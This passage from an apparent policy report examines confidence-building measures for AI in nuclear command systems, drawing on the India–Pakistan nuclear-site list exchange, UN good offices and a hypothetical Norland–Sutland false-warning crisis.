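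India and Pakistan have continued the exchange even when relations were very bad. It took place in January 2002, during a major military standoff. On 1 January 2026, diplomats handed over the lists simultaneously in Islamabad and New Delhi, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That was the 35th exchange in a row, and it came less than eight months after the May 2025 conflict, as Outlook India's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations Lists Amid Strained Ties* reported.

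It is harder to show that the agreement prevented any attacks. Mehmood found no confirmed attack or plan to attack a nuclear site since 1988, but admits that war plans are secret. Fear of retaliation might have protected the sites anyway. He presumes that both armed forces have entered the listed coordinates into their weapons as forbidden targets, which would be a benefit, but offers no direct evidence.

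Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, attribute the India-Pakistan agreement's long life to its narrow focus and modest aims, and warn that expanding it could weaken it. India twice proposed extending the ban on attacks to cities and economic targets. Pakistan refused because its weaker conventional forces made it rely more on nuclear threats. The agreement's survival is an exception to the Board's finding that states tend to abandon stand-alone measures. A yearly exchange of lists takes little effort, and stopping it would send an alarming signal.

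The agreement has an important gap as a model for NC3 because it protects only sites that hold nuclear material, which excludes command posts and warning radars that hold none. Its ban on "any action" that causes damage could cover malware that wrecks equipment, but copying data or planting dormant code would probably not violate it. Mehmood proposes a separate ban on disruptive cyberattacks against nuclear sites, or an informal understanding that the 1988 agreement already covers them. He also suggests that the two governments clarify whether they would tolerate spying.

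The blurred lists are also a model for the national reports on AI that participants in the 2025 youth forum proposed. Rivals could exchange these reports privately on a fixed date each year, naming the functions that AI supports but not the supplier, location or design.

India and Pakistan later added hotlines, notices of military exercises, advance notice of ballistic missile tests and an agreement on nuclear weapon accidents. These measures did not prevent a dangerous delay in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly acknowledge it until two days later. The agreement on missile tests covers only ballistic missiles. An incident arrangement for AI could fail in the same way if officials debated whether an event met its definition of an incident before contacting the other side.

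### The place of preventive diplomacy

Unlike a hotline, which helps once something has gone wrong, preventive diplomacy starts earlier. It is diplomatic action to stop a dispute from becoming a conflict, or a conflict from spreading. It could reduce the political tension that makes a false warning believable, though it would not correct the warning itself. If Norland and Sutland had calmed their dispute a month earlier, their leaders would have had less reason to expect an attack.

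In Asia, the main setting for such work is the Regional Forum of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its members include most nuclear-armed states: China, Russia and the United States, as well as India and Pakistan, which refuse to join the NPT, and North Korea, which withdrew from it. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore, told the Board that Asian measures are mostly informal and rely on dialogue and voluntary practice, whereas European ones tend to involve treaties and verification. According to the United Nations, she described the forum as the primary vehicle for confidence-building in Asia but of limited use in major disputes.

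The forum could help officials agree on terms. They could compare what they mean by an AI incident and practise sending a notification in an exercise, without discussing real weapons. The forum would be poorly suited to settling a crisis, because it works by consensus and the countries involved can keep the crisis off the agenda.

The UN can also offer its good offices, in which the Secretary-General or an envoy acts independently to carry messages, suggest compromises or bring the parties together. In October 1962, the acting Secretary-General, U Thant, asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to pause arms shipments to Cuba and President Kennedy to pause the American blockade. Kennedy did not lift the blockade, but Khrushchev agreed to a later request to keep his ships away from it for a time. That request let him hold back without appearing to yield to Kennedy.

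In the Norland example, the Secretary-General could help after the first day. If the two leaders had stopped speaking, an envoy could carry proposals for both sides to stand down. The envoy could also help them choose engineers from a neutral country to examine the altered files, although Norland might refuse to let outsiders near its warning software. But the UN has no missile warning system, so it could not have told Sutland or Norland whether the original alarm was real.

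### Secrecy, unequal capacity and bad timing

Participants in UNIDIR's 2021 workshop doubted that states would reveal their weaknesses to potential adversaries, and sending an incident notification means doing so while feeling threatened. In hour 1, Norland could wait until the backup software was running, but this might leave Sutland watching the bombers for another hour without an explanation. It could also send a vaguer message, saying only that a technical fault had caused a precautionary alert. The India–Pakistan lists suggest that vague information can still reassure people, provided the two sides have agreed in advance how vague it may be.

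Declarations about software, such as a pledge against cyber intrusions, are hard to verify. Inspectors have mostly monitored nuclear commitments by checking physical activities and tangible evidence, a method that suits AI poorly, according to SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. A software update can also make a true declaration false overnight. The difficulty of verification matters most for a general promise, such as a published doctrine that humans control NC3, because a government may gain by appearing more cautious than it is. It matters less for a notification of a fault, because a government with a real fault wants its rival to believe the message and can support it with visible actions, such as shutting down its bombers' engines.

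False declarations can be honest mistakes. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to report relevant activities every year, but Puscas describes the reports as scant and inconsistent. Some states are unwilling to take part, others lack trained staff, and some send wrong information because they lack time or their agencies have not coordinated. A mistaken declaration about NC3 could be worse than none if a rival discovered the error and assumed it was a lie.

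The Board worried that large differences in technical skill could create two classes of states, because those with fewer specialists could not carry out some measures. The problem also affects states without nuclear weapons. An intruder might route an operation through servers in a country that had no one able to investigate it, and that country could not answer Norland's questions through the UN's cyber contact directory or any other channel. Nuclear-armed states therefore have a selfish reason to pay for training that country's engineers.

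Caballero-Anthony said the central paradox of confidence-building is that states need it most when they trust each other least and are least willing to cooperate. In response, the Board favoured small, practical steps that do not depend on wider political agreement. States can also agree on measures before a crisis and use them so regularly that stopping would attract attention. This approach plausibly explains why the India–Pakistan exchange has succeeded, but it cannot help rivals that never reach a first agreement.

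During President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Days earlier, security experts from both countries had urged the two governments to prepare for an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network, which could leave leaders minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

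*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit itself produced no formal AI agreement. The two announcements also used different terms. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote of "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). The two governments can reconcile these terms more easily than they can decide whether a false missile warning would count as an incident and which officers would answer the call.
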